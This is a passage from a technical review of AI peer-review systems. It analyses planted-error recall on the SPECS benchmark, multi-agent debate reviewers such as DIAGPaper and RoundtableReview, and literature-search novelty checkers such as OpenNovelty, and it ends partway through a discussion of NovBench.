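SPECS, the planted-error benchmark for this system, takes its name from the five criteria. Biswas and colleagues started with 120 papers from AAAI's 2025 conference whose LaTeX source was available online and compiled without errors. GPT-5.4 then edited the source to plant one error at a time. An evaluation error could be a missing baseline or metric, or a misinterpretation of the data. The model also had to describe the error and give the file and line numbers of the passage it changed. A program kept the edit only if the original passage was at the given location and the altered paper still compiled.

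This produced 783 altered papers. The full system and a baseline with a single review prompt each reviewed all of them. An LLM judge counted an error as found only if it could quote a passage from the review that identified that specific error. The "targeted stage" column shows the recall of the one stage meant to catch each kind of error.

| Kind of planted error | Number | Single prompt | Targeted stage | Full system |
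|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The full system found 500 errors and the single prompt found 336. The improvement is statistically significant for every kind of error.

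The judge seems reliable, since two people checked 40 of its verdicts and both agreed with 39. The planted errors are more doubtful, since two other people inspected a random sample of 35 and both considered only 22 serious enough for a reviewer to raise. They accepted five of the six story errors and six of the seven correctness errors, but only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the gain on story errors, which is also the largest, is the most trustworthy. Much of the gain on presentation may come from errors too minor for a reviewer to raise.

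### Findings lost in the merge

The full system reported fewer significance errors than its significance stage found. The stage found 82 of the 154 errors, but the final review contained only 69, so at least 13 were lost between the stage and the review. More were lost if the final review included any that the stage had missed.

Merging may have lost findings on the other four criteria too, even though the final review found more errors on each of them than the stage targeting it. The final review draws on all five stages, and a stage can find errors outside its own criterion. For example, the evaluations stage found 107 of the 159 evaluation errors, and the final review found 120. If the other stages found 25 that the evaluations stage missed, the five stages together would have found 132, and merging would have lost 12. Biswas and colleagues saved the output of every stage, so they could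 count any losses, but they report only how each stage did separately.

They also don't explain why significance suffered most. The self-critique may be partly responsible, because it checks the draft against the paper, and a complaint that the idea has already been published could look unsupported when the evidence is in other papers. The model may also have dropped some findings because they were minor, which would be good judgement if most of the planted significance errors were as weak as the human check suggests. Comparing the draft with the final review would at least show whether the findings disappeared before or after the self-critique.

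Numbering every finding can make such losses visible. The merging call would mark each number as kept, combined or dropped, and give a reason for each drop. A short program could check that no number is missing. The model could still drop a good finding for a bad reason, but a person could read the dropped findings and correct the prompt. Keeping every finding is not a good alternative, because the AAAI reviews were already longer than many readers wanted.

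### Stages, tools or extra computation

The full SPECS system found more planted errors than one particular prompt, but the results don't show how much of the gain comes from giving each criterion its own stage, because the system had other advantages. Biswas and colleagues describe the baseline only as a single review prompt with no intermediate stages. They don't say how detailed the prompt was, whether the model could run code and search the web, or how many tokens it could use. They also withhold the system's exact prompts to make it harder for authors to game future reviews, so other researchers can't rerun the comparison.

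The full system did more work than the baseline, making at least eight model calls per paper instead of one. Suppose a paper has nine pages, with 800 tokens per page of text and 1,500 per page image. Reading the PDF once as both text and images, plus the markdown copy, would take about 28,000 tokens. Eight calls that each read all of this again, plus 1,500 tokens of findings from each earlier call, would take about 265,000, not counting reasoning or search results.

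Running the single-prompt baseline twice might have found as many errors as the full system. If each review found 43% of the errors and their misses were independent, together they would find 67%, compared with the full system's 64%. The real figure would be lower because two reviews from the same model tend to miss the same errors, but the full system made eight calls, so the baseline could be run eight times with the same number of calls. A better prompt might also have helped. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, a much longer prompt raised GPT-5.5's recall by 17 percentage points, close to the 21-point gain here, though the two tests used different errors.

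Some evidence suggests that the criteria themselves matter. Each stage was better than the other four at finding its own kind of error, so the separate prompts did direct the model's attention. But the stages also differed in their tools and inputs. The significance stage had web search and the results of four earlier stages, so its lead over the baseline can't be attributed to its narrow question alone. Its searches could also have found the original, unaltered papers, which Biswas and colleagues don't mention blocking. The correctness stage, which could run code, beat the baseline by only eight points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

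A budget-matched test would need at least these three versions, all with the same model, settings, files, tools and total number of tokens:

| Version | First part of the budget | Last part of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | One call for each of the five criteria | Draft, self-critique, final review |
| Repeated general review | Five calls with the same general prompt | Draft, self-critique, final review |
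| One detailed prompt | One long call covering all five criteria | More time in the same call to recheck the paper |

If separate stages worked better than the repeated general review, the difference would come from the criteria, because both versions make eight calls and merge the results the same way. If one detailed prompt did as well as the separate stages, a builder could keep the criteria and drop the extra calls.

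The test should also count false alarms. SPECS leaves these out, so it is unknown how many of the other criticisms in these reviews were correct. Running each version on the unaltered papers and having experts judge a sample of its criticisms would give an estimate of precision. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details — Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a later study that set out to compare the factual accuracy and usefulness of AI reviews at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing.

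### What authors and reviewers thought

AAAI's survey of authors, reviewers and senior committee members received 5,834 responses. In each response, the respondent rated one human or AI review by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from -2 to 2. The table shows the five largest of the six differences that favoured the AI reviews, and all three that favoured the human reviews.

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
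|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 (worse) |
| Made technical errors of its own | +0.22 (worse) |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 (worse) |

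Respondents thus thought that the AI reviews caught more errors but also made more of their own, as one would expect from a system that checks a paper five times and reports most of what it finds.

Only 2,009 of these voluntary responses concerned AI reviews, so at least 91% of the AI reviews received no rating, and the people who responded may not be typical. Respondents also knew which reviews were AI-generated, and 57.8% said they had expected AI reviews to be useful. Knowing that AI wrote a review could raise or lower the rating a reader gives it, depending on what the reader already thinks of AI.

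The averages also mix different groups of raters. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate all reviews more harshly than committee members do, the pooled comparison makes the human reviews look worse than they are. Comparing ratings within each group, as Biswas and colleagues also did, avoids this problem.

Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, while 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The most frequent complaint in the written comments was weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact. The final reviews on SPECS also had their lowest recall on significance, so a dedicated stage with web search evidently did not solve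 the problem.

### One merged review or several separate reports

AAAI hid each AI review from the human reviewers until they had submitted their own, so it couldn't influence their first opinions. Senior committee members could read it immediately, and used it along with the human reviews to decide which papers advanced to the second phase. Authors could reply only if their paper reached that phase, so a false criticism could count against a paper before its authors could answer it. AAAI has kept this order for its 2027 conference, although it planned to revise the system itself after the first pilot.

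The European Conference on Information Systems (ECIS) has chosen a simpler design for 2027, in which one prompt covers theory, method, framing, phenomenon and composition. Its developers picked the prompt after testing many, and the reviewer also draws on past submissions to the conference. According to ECIS 2027's *FAQ*, the AI review can replace a third reviewer, so the organisers will recruit only two people per paper. Missed flaws therefore matter more than at AAAI, where the AI review replaced nobody. ECIS reports no recall or precision for its reviewer, so we cannot tell whether separate stages would find more flaws.

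CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, has chosen tools that each do one job. Cox, Tang and colleagues argue in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (2026) that people and automated systems fail in different ways, so a reliable narrow check can catch something a person missed. One tool checks that a submission is complete, for instance that authors who have agreed to review have valid researcher IDs. Another suggests three possible reviewers for each paper. A third flags papers that may deserve rejection without review, for example because they reveal their authors' names, and a person checks each flagged paper.

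These tools need no merging step because each result goes separately to the person who can act on it. Most results are quick to verify. An organiser can confirm in a minute that a paper names its authors, but checking a claim that its contribution is insignificant may take hours of reading.

The organisers also described a fourth tool that is much closer to AAAI's design. It would assess each paper for originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity, and its report would help a senior committee member decide whether the paper should go to full review. CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* presents this report as part of the screening, but Cox and colleagues list it as not used in the conference's peer review.

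## Making agents debate or answer one another

In a debate, one agent answers another's argument, and either may change its position. Agents that only divide the work don't have to defend their findings. Each stage of the AAAI-26 system, for example, reads the earlier stages' findings but doesn't argue with them. Debate is meant to improve the criticisms a reviewer already has, while dividing the work mainly helps it find more problems. A system can do both, for instance by giving each criterion to a separate agent and having another agent defend the paper.

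### How an answer can improve a criticism

The case for debate is that an answer to a criticism can spare the paper's author from reading a false one, and even an answer that fails shows the reviewer the best defence, so the reviewer can make the criticism more precise.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system in which five sceptical agents look for limitations that a paper's authors haven't admitted, and an advocate agent defends the paper. One sceptic objected that a paper on audio synthesis claimed broad applicability but tested only singing and single instruments playing one note at a time. The advocate replied that the paper presented broader use as a direction, not a demonstrated result. The sceptic then argued more narrowly that, even within audio synthesis, the tests were too limited to support the abstract's claim of "high-fidelity generation". A moderator agent accepted this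 and asked for a closer look at the model's architecture and the missing tests with several instruments.

A rebuttal can also remove a false criticism. Suppose a reviewer agent complains that the invented paper on image classifiers never compares its method with the strongest rival. An author agent, which defends the paper, quotes the row of the results table that gives the rival's accuracies. The reviewer agent checks the table and withdraws the complaint.

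But a rebuttal can remove a true criticism in the same way. Suppose the reviewer agent objects that the new method trained for 90 passes and the standard method for 30, although the paper claims equal training budgets on page 5. The author agent replies that "budget" means computing time, and that each pass of the new method uses a third as much. That would make the budgets equal, but nothing in the paper indicates that the passes differ in this way. If the reviewer agent accepts this reply, the paper's worst flaw disappears from the review. A builder could guard against this by requiring every rebuttal to quote evidence from the paper other than the disputed claim.

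### Shared errors and conformity

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If a reviewer agent misreads an equation, the author agent may misread it too and concede the point. Using models from different companies should help, but in Kim and colleagues' study, even such models repeated one another's points far more often than human reviewers did.

Discussion can also produce conformity, where an agent changes its position because others disagree and not because their argument is good. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that debate can lower performance when agents are bad at resisting persuasive but wrong reasoning. In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine general benchmarks. The methods did not consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies, even when they used more computation.

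Human reviewers also influence one another. Kargaran and colleagues found that a reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores were the strongest predictors of how that reviewer's score changed after the rebuttal. Some of this influence may be reasonable, since another reviewer may have noticed a real flaw.

In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) tested rebuttals on 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions, using the open model gpt-oss-120b. They gave reviewer agents different personas, such as a theorist and an empiricist. An author agent then wrote one rebuttal to all the reviews, and each reviewer agent could respond once. For the three personas in the ablation, adding the rebuttal lowered F1 on accept-or-reject decisions by 5 to 9 points. All three wrongly accepted more papers and wrongly rejected fewer, as one would expect if they gave in too easily. The test measured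 only decisions, so the rebuttals may still have removed some false criticisms.

One precaution is to keep agents apart while they form their first opinions. In *Tree-of-Concerns*, the five sceptics can't see one another's claims until their separate debates with the advocate are over.

### DIAGPaper's reviewer and author agents

Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGPaper*, describe a system that debates each criticism separately. It works in four steps:

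1. A "customizer" agent reads the paper and writes questions that suit it, such as whether the results include error estimates. Each question goes to its own reviewer agent.
2. Each reviewer agent lists criticisms, with their type and their location in the paper.
3. An author agent checks each criticism against the full paper, and rates how valid it is and how strong the evidence is. The two agents argue for up to three rounds. The system drops any criticism whose combined score is below 0.4.
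4. A "prioritizer" ranks the criticisms that survive and shows the user the most severe ones.

The prioritizer calculates severity as follows:

severity = 0.5 × impact + 0.3 × validity + 0.2 × evidence

Impact is how often a type of criticism appears in meta-reviews, divided by how often it appears in individual reviews. Zou and colleagues estimated it from more than 15,000 papers. If complaints about baselines appeared in 30% of meta-reviews and 40% of individual reviews, their impact would be 0.75. A baseline criticism with a validity of 0.8 and evidence of 0.5 would have a severity of 0.715. If complaints about typos had an impact of 0.1, even an indisputable typo would have a severity of only 0.55. The method's weakness is that impact depends only on the type of criticism, so a trivial missing baseline gets the same impact as a fatal one.

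DIAGPaper's 12 reviewer agents made 36 criticisms of one paper on language models for antibodies, and 14 survived. One of the rejected criticisms was that the paper had not tried other training objectives. The author agent pointed to the paper's explicit justification and its experiments, and the criticism scored 0.32. Zou and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected criticisms were correct. Even if half of the 36 had been wrong, removing 22 would have lost at least four correct ones. On average, DIAGPaper removes about 60% of its criticisms in this step. The debates in *Tree-of-Concerns* removed 13.6%, so the share a debate removes depends heavily on its rules.

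Zou and colleagues tested DIAGPaper on two benchmarks, AAAR and ReviewCritique. AAAR contains 993 papers with ordinary human reviews, while ReviewCritique has 100 papers for which area chairs marked each part of the human reviews as valid or invalid. F1 measures how closely a system's criticisms match the human ones in meaning.

| System | F1 on AAAR | F1 on ReviewCritique (valid criticisms) |
|---|---|---|
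| DIAGPaper | 51.9 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o, single agent | 47.4 | 46.2 |
| MARG | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| AgentReview | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| DIAGPaper with 20 fixed questions | not reported | 48.6 |
| DIAGPaper without the prioritizer | not reported | 48.5 |
| DIAGPaper without the author agent | not reported | 45.2 |

*AgentReview* (2024) describes a simulated committee whose agents play reviewers, authors and area chairs. Wu and colleagues describe it as a testbed for studying peer review, but later papers often use it as a baseline reviewer. In one of these, *ScholarPeer* (2026), an LLM judge preferred the paper's own system overall. Given AgentReview's intended purpose, its low scores in that comparison are weak evidence against debate.

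Of the ablations, removing the author agent hurt DIAGPaper's performance most, leaving it slightly below GPT-4o alone. But this removed both the debate and the only check on the criticisms. A single call telling the model to delete unsupported criticisms might have worked as well as the debate, but the ablations don't include one.

If the rebuttals work as intended, DIAGPaper should also repeat fewer of the criticisms that area chairs marked as invalid. Zou and colleagues measure this by dividing a system's F1 on the invalid criticisms by the product of its precision and recall on the valid ones. Lower is better, and DIAGPaper has the best result, 14.9 against GPT-4o's 18.8. Most of that lead comes from the division. Undoing it gives an F1 on the invalid criticisms of about 40.0 for DIAGPaper and 41.1 for GPT-4o. Zou and colleagues warn that the undivided figure can make a model that writes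 nonsense look good, but that is hardly a concern with these two systems. The author agent seems to have done little to stop DIAGPaper from repeating human reviewers' mistakes.

Three senior PhD students also judged 50 criticisms that matched no human review, drawn from DIAGPaper and four other systems. They rated 88.9% of DIAGPaper's criticisms valid, compared with 71.4% of GPT-4o's, but rated a smaller share realistic to act on (67.8% against 85.7%). Most of DIAGPaper's errors were excessive demands, such as large extra experiments, which a good author agent should have argued against.

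DIAGPaper did worse when *Tree-of-Concerns* used it as a baseline on 100 papers. Its precision was 11.7%, compared with 14.4% for a single prompt and 40.3% for the system from *Tree-of-Concerns*. That benchmark counts only limitations the authors hadn't admitted, which DIAGPaper wasn't designed to find. The *Tree-of-Concerns* system also uses debate, but none of its ablations removes only the advocate, so the result doesn't show how much the debate contributed.

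### Authors rank three reports on their own papers

Havranek and Irsova compared debate to a single pass by asking the feedback's intended recipients. They had built two debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, and expected them to do better than the single pass. They preregistered their plan, which made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the result.

For each of 44 meta-analyses in economics (studies that combine the results of earlier studies), the paper's authors received three AI reports, two from the debate tools and one from a single pass by a frontier model. The reports shared a length and template. Without knowing which system had written which, the authors ranked them by how useful they were for improving the paper.

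Authors ranked the single pass better than mad-research by an average of 0.66 rank points (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and better than paper-workshop by 0.57 (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three without ties, the average ranks were about 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research. The authors clearly preferred the single pass but were far from unanimous, since the two gaps would have averaged 1.5 if it had come first every time. Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass.

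An LLM judge would have led to the opposite conclusion. Gemini, the only judge whose model family had written none of the reports, would have ranked paper-workshop first. Authors who remembered their journal's referee report usually ranked it first and never last, while three AI judges almost always ranked it last. The authors may have been biased, because they were ranking the referee report from memory and knew where it came from.

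The experiment covers only one field and two debate tools. The papers were already finished, so their authors may have had little use for suggestions that required new analysis. Imposing a common length kept longer reports from winning on length alone, but it may have forced the debate tools to leave out good criticisms. Usefulness as judged by an author also differs from correctness, since an author may dislike a true criticism. Havranek and Irsova treat whether AI should referee papers as a separate question.

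### RoundtableReview's compulsory disagreement

In *Discuss More, Comment Less*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) report better results for a debate system called RoundtableReview. Six agents, all running on GLM-5.2, play roles such as academic expert and industry manager. Each agent reviews the paper alone and makes up to three comments, then labels every other agent's comments "agreement", "needs improvement" or "disagreement". It may agree with at most five comments and must disagree with at least three. The system discards a comment if three of the five other agents oppose it. The agents can revise or withdraw their remaining comments before a weighted vote, and a chair agent writes the final report.

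Zhou and colleagues judged the reviews by their effect on papers. Two AI writing systems, ARIS and PaperOrchestra, each drafted 40 papers and revised them in response to a review. Three LLM judges then compared the versions revised after RoundtableReview with those revised after a review by GLM-5.2 alone. The table shows the judges' verdicts on overall quality.

| Writing system | LLM judge | GLM-5.2 alone better | Tie | RoundtableReview better |
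|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIS | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 42.5% |
| ARIS | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| ARIS | Qwen3.8 Max | 50.0% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| PaperOrchestra | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| PaperOrchestra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| PaperOrchestra | Qwen3.8 Max | 17.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |

RoundtableReview won two of the six comparisons, lost three and tied one. It beat the reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2 in all six. Human annotators also preferred it to GLM-5.2 alone. With ARIS, they chose its version in about 14 of 18 judgements, but those came from three people comparing six papers, and their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.087).

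The discussion itself seems to have added little. The LLM judges preferred the revised paper to the first draft 87.5% to 97.5% of the time with the full system, and 82.5% to 95% of the time without the discussion. For any one judge and writing system, the difference was at most three papers in 40. RoundtableReview made about four comments per paper with or without the discussion, compared with 15 to 18 from GLM-5.2 alone, so the low count must come mainly from the limits on comments and votes.

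Requiring agents to disagree is meant to prevent conformity, but it can remove sound comments. Six agents that must each oppose three comments produce at least 18 objections. Three objections are enough to discard a comment, so the rule could remove up to six of the 18 initial comments even if all were correct.

Instructions to disagree may also change what agents write more than what they conclude. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions in friendly, neutral or hostile tones. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But their final answers matched their initial ones in more than 92% of comparisons, whichever models took part.

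When models changed their answers, they had usually conceded completely first. In two-member debates between copies of one model, a member that reported strong agreement with a mildly disagreeing peer switched its answer every time. Members that reported mild disagreement in return switched at most 3.1% of the time. Hostile instructions produced mild disagreement more often between models from different families (43.7% of replies) than between copies of one model (12.0%), which is a reason to give a reviewer agent and an author agent different backbone models. Qian's questions have no right answers, though, so the experiment can't show whether the switches were improvements. A flaw in a paper may also be easier to settle by argument than a difference of opinion.

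### Whether the results conflict

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they compared debate with different things and used different judges.

| Study | Debate compared with | How the study judged success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-4o alone | Match with human criticisms | Debate better |
| Sahu and colleagues | The same reviewers without a rebuttal | Match with ICLR decisions | Debate worse |
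| Havranek and Irsova | One pass by a frontier model | Authors' rankings of reports | Debate worse |
| Zhou and colleagues | GLM-5.2 alone | Quality of revised AI-written papers | LLM judges split, people preferred debate |

A general preference for debate among LLM judges can't explain the differences. Gemini preferred a debate tool that the meta-analysis authors did not, but with ARIS, two of Zhou and colleagues' three LLM judges preferred the single model while the human annotators preferred the debate. The authors' rankings deserve more weight than the annotators' preferences because the rankings cover 44 papers instead of six, and the authors knew their own papers well.

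These two results could also both be true. A human author can read a long report and ignore the bad suggestions, while an AI writing system may try to follow all of them. Four selected comments might help the AI system more than fifteen unselected ones, even if an author would prefer the longer list. Havranek and Irsova's experiment would have hidden any such advantage because the reports were all the same length.

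The backbone models may matter too. DIAGPaper's gains came with GPT-4o and older open models, which probably made more errors for an author agent to catch than current models would. None of these studies ran the same debate on both an older model and a current one, so this explanation is untested.

Differences in compute strengthen the negative result and weaken the positive ones. Paper-workshop lost despite using far more tokens than the single pass. DIAGPaper and RoundtableReview made many more model calls than the single models they were compared with, and RoundtableReview's agents could also retrieve papers, patents and code. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) uses a better control for a related design, in which a reviewer revises its existing concerns. The control repeats the original search for problems instead, using nearly the same number of calls and generated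 tokens.

A similar control for debate would replace each rebuttal with a check of the same criticism by an agent that hasn't seen any argument about it. Experts could then judge a sample of the criticisms that each version removed. This would show how often rebuttals remove true criticisms, and whether they remove more false ones than the checks do.

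## Checking novelty against prior literature

Agents that debate a paper can't tell whether its idea is new if none of them has read the earlier work. Many recent systems therefore search for related publications before judging a paper's contributions.

### Why a model without search judges novelty badly

Without a literature search, an automated reviewer can compare a submission only with papers covered by its backbone model's training data. It therefore misses the most recent work, which new submissions often overlap with. Even for older papers, the model's information may be too vague for a detailed comparison. Some reviewers still do no search, including the Automated Reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). Its accept-or-reject accuracy was 69.1% for papers from before the model's knowledge cutoff and 66.0% for later ones, but this is weak evidence of how well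 it judges novelty, which is only one reason to accept a paper.

The paper is also a biased source on its own novelty. Authors often claim to be the first to do something, and describe earlier work in a way that makes their own look different. A model that has nothing to check this account against will tend to repeat it. *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025) found that the models it tested gave papers the highest novelty score whether experts had scored them high or low.

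### How often reviews criticise novelty

In *Mind the Blind Spots*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured which aspects of a paper human and model reviews focus on. They used 676 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024. For each one, they extracted the main strengths and weaknesses from the meta-review and added details from the individual reviews. The model o3-mini then labelled each point as being about impact, novelty, clarity, validity or nothing specific. Its labels agreed well with the researchers' own (kappa 0.79).

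Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 reviewed the same papers without search: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1, o1-mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All of them focused on technical validity and rarely listed a lack of novelty as a weakness, although the human reviewers often did. Agreement with the human reviews, measured by F1, averaged 0.771 for validity but 0.126 for novelty as a weakness.

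The prompt may explain part of this gap. Shin and colleagues requested a critical review for a top AI conference without mentioning novelty, and they didn't try other prompts. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on their data, it criticised novelty about as often as people do. But its overall F1, which measures how well it matched the human reviewers on which part of a paper to discuss and why, fell from 0.348 to 0.306. The model may have learned how often to criticise novelty without learning when the criticism is justified. Newer models may behave differently, and a prompt can make any model discuss novelty, but telling a model to do so doesn't give it knowledge of papers it has never read.

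### How OpenNovelty checks a claim

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system that tests a paper's claims against quotations from earlier papers. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works in six steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** The model describes the paper's core task in 5 to 15 words and lists one to three contributions, such as a method or dataset, with the authors' exact words. It describes the task in general terms, because earlier papers couldn't have used names that these authors invented.
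2. **Write queries.** For the core task and each contribution, it writes one query and two paraphrases in different terminology, which makes 6 to 12 queries in total.
3. **Retrieve and filter.** An academic search engine, Wispaper, returns hundreds or thousands of papers. The system keeps those with the best relevance rating and removes duplicates, the submission itself and anything published after it. It then selects up to 50 papers for the core task and 10 for each contribution.
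4. **Compare.** The model reads the full text of the submission alongside one candidate from the contribution searches at a time. For each claim, it decides whether the candidate can refute the claim, cannot refute it, or leaves the matter unclear.
5. **Quote.** To reach a "can refute" verdict, the model must quote a passage from each paper. A program looks for both passages in the source texts, and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if it doesn't find them.
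6. **Report.** A template assembles the verdicts, quotations and a map of related work, without further model calls.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of AgentGym-RL, a framework for training agents over many steps. Twelve queries returned 2,328 results, which the filters reduced to 73 papers. In one of these, the researchers trained agents in a single environment, while AgentGym-RL covered web navigation, games and other settings. The model concluded that this paper could not refute the claim to a broader framework.

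The filters ignore citation counts, because a paper from last month may have no citations and still contain the same idea. Comparing full texts takes a lot of compute, though. A submission with three contributions can require 30 comparisons, which use about 960,000 input tokens if each comparison includes two papers of 16,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues ran OpenNovelty on more than 500 highly rated ICLR 2026 submissions and published every report, so the procedure works at that scale and anyone can inspect its evidence. Their preliminary analysis suggests it can find closely related papers that authors may have overlooked. They leave for future work how many relevant papers it misses, how often a "can refute" verdict is right, and whether its assessments agree with reviewers' novelty scores. The system ignores figures and can't reliably compare equations, so it is poorly suited to a paper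 whose main contribution is a new formula.

### Four ways to misjudge one claim

The invented paper on image classifiers, submitted in September 2025, claims to present "the first method that repeats training images according to how badly the network classifies them". The system rewrites this claim as "choosing how often to repeat training examples from the model's current errors". It then writes three queries, one with the phrase "hard example selection". Four possible references, also invented, could lead it to misjudge the claim's novelty.

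| Title | First public version | Content | Correct treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Importance sampling for speech recognition" | 2019 | Repeats recordings according to the model's errors | Challenges the claim |
| "Learning from hard images" | 2022 | Removes images that probably have wrong labels | Related, but no challenge |
| "Adaptive repetition for vision" | March 2026 | Uses the submission's method | Too late to count |
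| "Error-guided image training" | None | Doesn't exist | Leave out |

The search may miss the speech recognition paper because it uses different terms and comes from another field, and no later step can make up for this. *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026) describes another system for novelty reports, with two remedies. The system follows the submission's references, and the references in those papers, to build a collection of up to 200 papers. It also compares each claim with about 32,000 contributions from accepted ICLR papers, grouped by theme, so that a match depends less on shared terminology.

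A builder can test the search on papers whose reviewers named an overlooked earlier work, by counting how often it returns that work. Zhang and colleagues plan a benchmark of this kind. If the search finds the key paper 70% of the time, and the comparison then recognises its importance 80% of the time, the system will catch only 56% of false novelty claims. When the system finds no conflict, it should therefore report that none of the papers examined challenges the claim, not that the claim is new.

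"Learning from hard images" sounds like the same idea, and a model that sees only titles and abstracts could easily conclude that it is. To check, the model can compare the full methods and quote the relevant passage from each paper. Here, one quotation would describe repeating images and the other removing them. Reading one candidate at a time also makes the model less likely to attribute one paper's method to another. Phan and colleagues built a check on reviewers' novelty comments that gives the LLM judge only the title and abstract of each earlier paper, so their judge could also mistake similar-sounding ideas for the same one.

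A search run months after the submission deadline can return the March 2026 paper. A date cut-off removes it. The builder should date each candidate by its earliest public version, because a 2026 journal article may have been available as a preprint since 2024. The cut-off should be the submission date, adjusted for the venue's policy on concurrent work.

A cut-off doesn't remove the submission's own preprint, which may have appeared before the deadline and would look like complete proof that the work isn't new. OpenNovelty searches for the same title, identifier or PDF address. A check on titles alone would miss a preprint that the authors had since renamed.

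The fourth reference is a fabrication, and a model can easily fabricate one when asked what the authors failed to cite. To prevent this, the system should let the model cite only papers that the search returned, by their identifiers, and have a program look for every quotation in the source text. OpenNovelty's program accepts approximate matches, so small differences in the extracted text don't invalidate a real quotation.

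Verifying a quotation shows only that the words appear in the paper, so a person still has to judge whether they undermine the claim. OpenNovelty's rule for unverified quotations can also hide a true finding. If the model retrieved the speech recognition paper but misquoted it, the verdict would become "cannot refute". Zhang and colleagues accept this risk because they think false refutations harm authors more than missed ones. Changing the verdict to "unclear" instead would also protect authors, and would prompt a human reviewer to check the paper.

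### Search in the Stanford Agentic Reviewer

Stanford Agentic Reviewer uses the papers it finds to write a full review instead of a separate novelty report. Its developers, Yixing Jiang and Andrew Ng, describe the process in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*. The agent writes search queries at several levels of detail, aimed at baselines, papers on the same problem and papers with related techniques. It searches arXiv and selects the most relevant results by title and abstract. For each one, it decides whether the abstract is enough or whether to summarise the full text, and which parts the summary should focus on. It then writes the review from the submission and these abstracts and summaries.

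Comparing the submission with summaries of prior papers takes far fewer tokens than comparing it with dozens of full papers, but a summary can leave out the detail that separates two methods. The agent also can't find papers that aren't on arXiv, so Jiang and Ng expect less accurate reviews in fields where researchers seldom post there.

The agent rates a paper on seven qualities: originality, importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to other researchers, and how well the paper explains its place in the literature. A linear regression then combines the ratings into an overall score, using weights that Jiang and Ng fitted on 150 ICLR 2025 submissions. On 147 other submissions, the rank correlation between the agent's score and one human reviewer's was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers.

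Jiang and Ng take this as a sign that the agent is approaching human-level performance. But by the same reasoning as for the ACL Rolling Review scores, a machine could reach at most about 0.64 here (the square root of 0.41). The agent's score ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 75% of the time, compared with 84% for a single human score. The human score had an advantage because it had helped determine the decision.

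These results are for the overall score. Jiang and Ng don't report testing the originality rating separately or running the agent without search, so we can't tell how much the retrieved papers helped.

### NovBench

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NovBench*, tested novelty comments directly, using 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023 and what their reviewers had written about novelty. The models didn't receive the whole paper. They saw only the sentences in its introduction that describe what is new, about five per paper, and had to write positive, neutral and negative comments. Four automatic measures graded the result:

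- Relevance, from 1 to 5, is how closely the comments match the introduction's claims.
- Correctness, from 0 to 1, is how closely the mix of positive, neutral and negative comments matches the human mix.
- Coverage is the share of human comments for which the model made one with a similar meaning.
- Clarity combines the use of keywords from the introduction, sentence length and fluency.

The formula for correctness is

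correctness = 1 − (|p₁ − t₁| + |p₂ − t₂| + |p₃ − t₃|) / 2

where p is the model's share of positive, neutral and negative comments, and t is the human share. If the human comments are 60% positive, 20% neutral and 20% negative, and the model's are 80%, 20% and 0%, its correctness is 0.8. A model could score a perfect 1 while praising the wrong contributions.

Relevance is a more seriously flawed measure because it rewards a model for repeating the paper's claims, which is one of the faults a novelty check should correct. Human reviewers' comments scored only 2.79, while GPT-4o's scored 3.70. Wu and colleagues explain that human reviewers draw on their knowledge of the field and don't closely restate the introduction. Coverage is more informative because it compares the model's comments with the human reviewers' comments.

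Wu and colleagues tested 11 general models and 8 that other researchers had fine-tuned on reviews. They also ran each model with retrieved titles and abstracts. The table shows six of the models.

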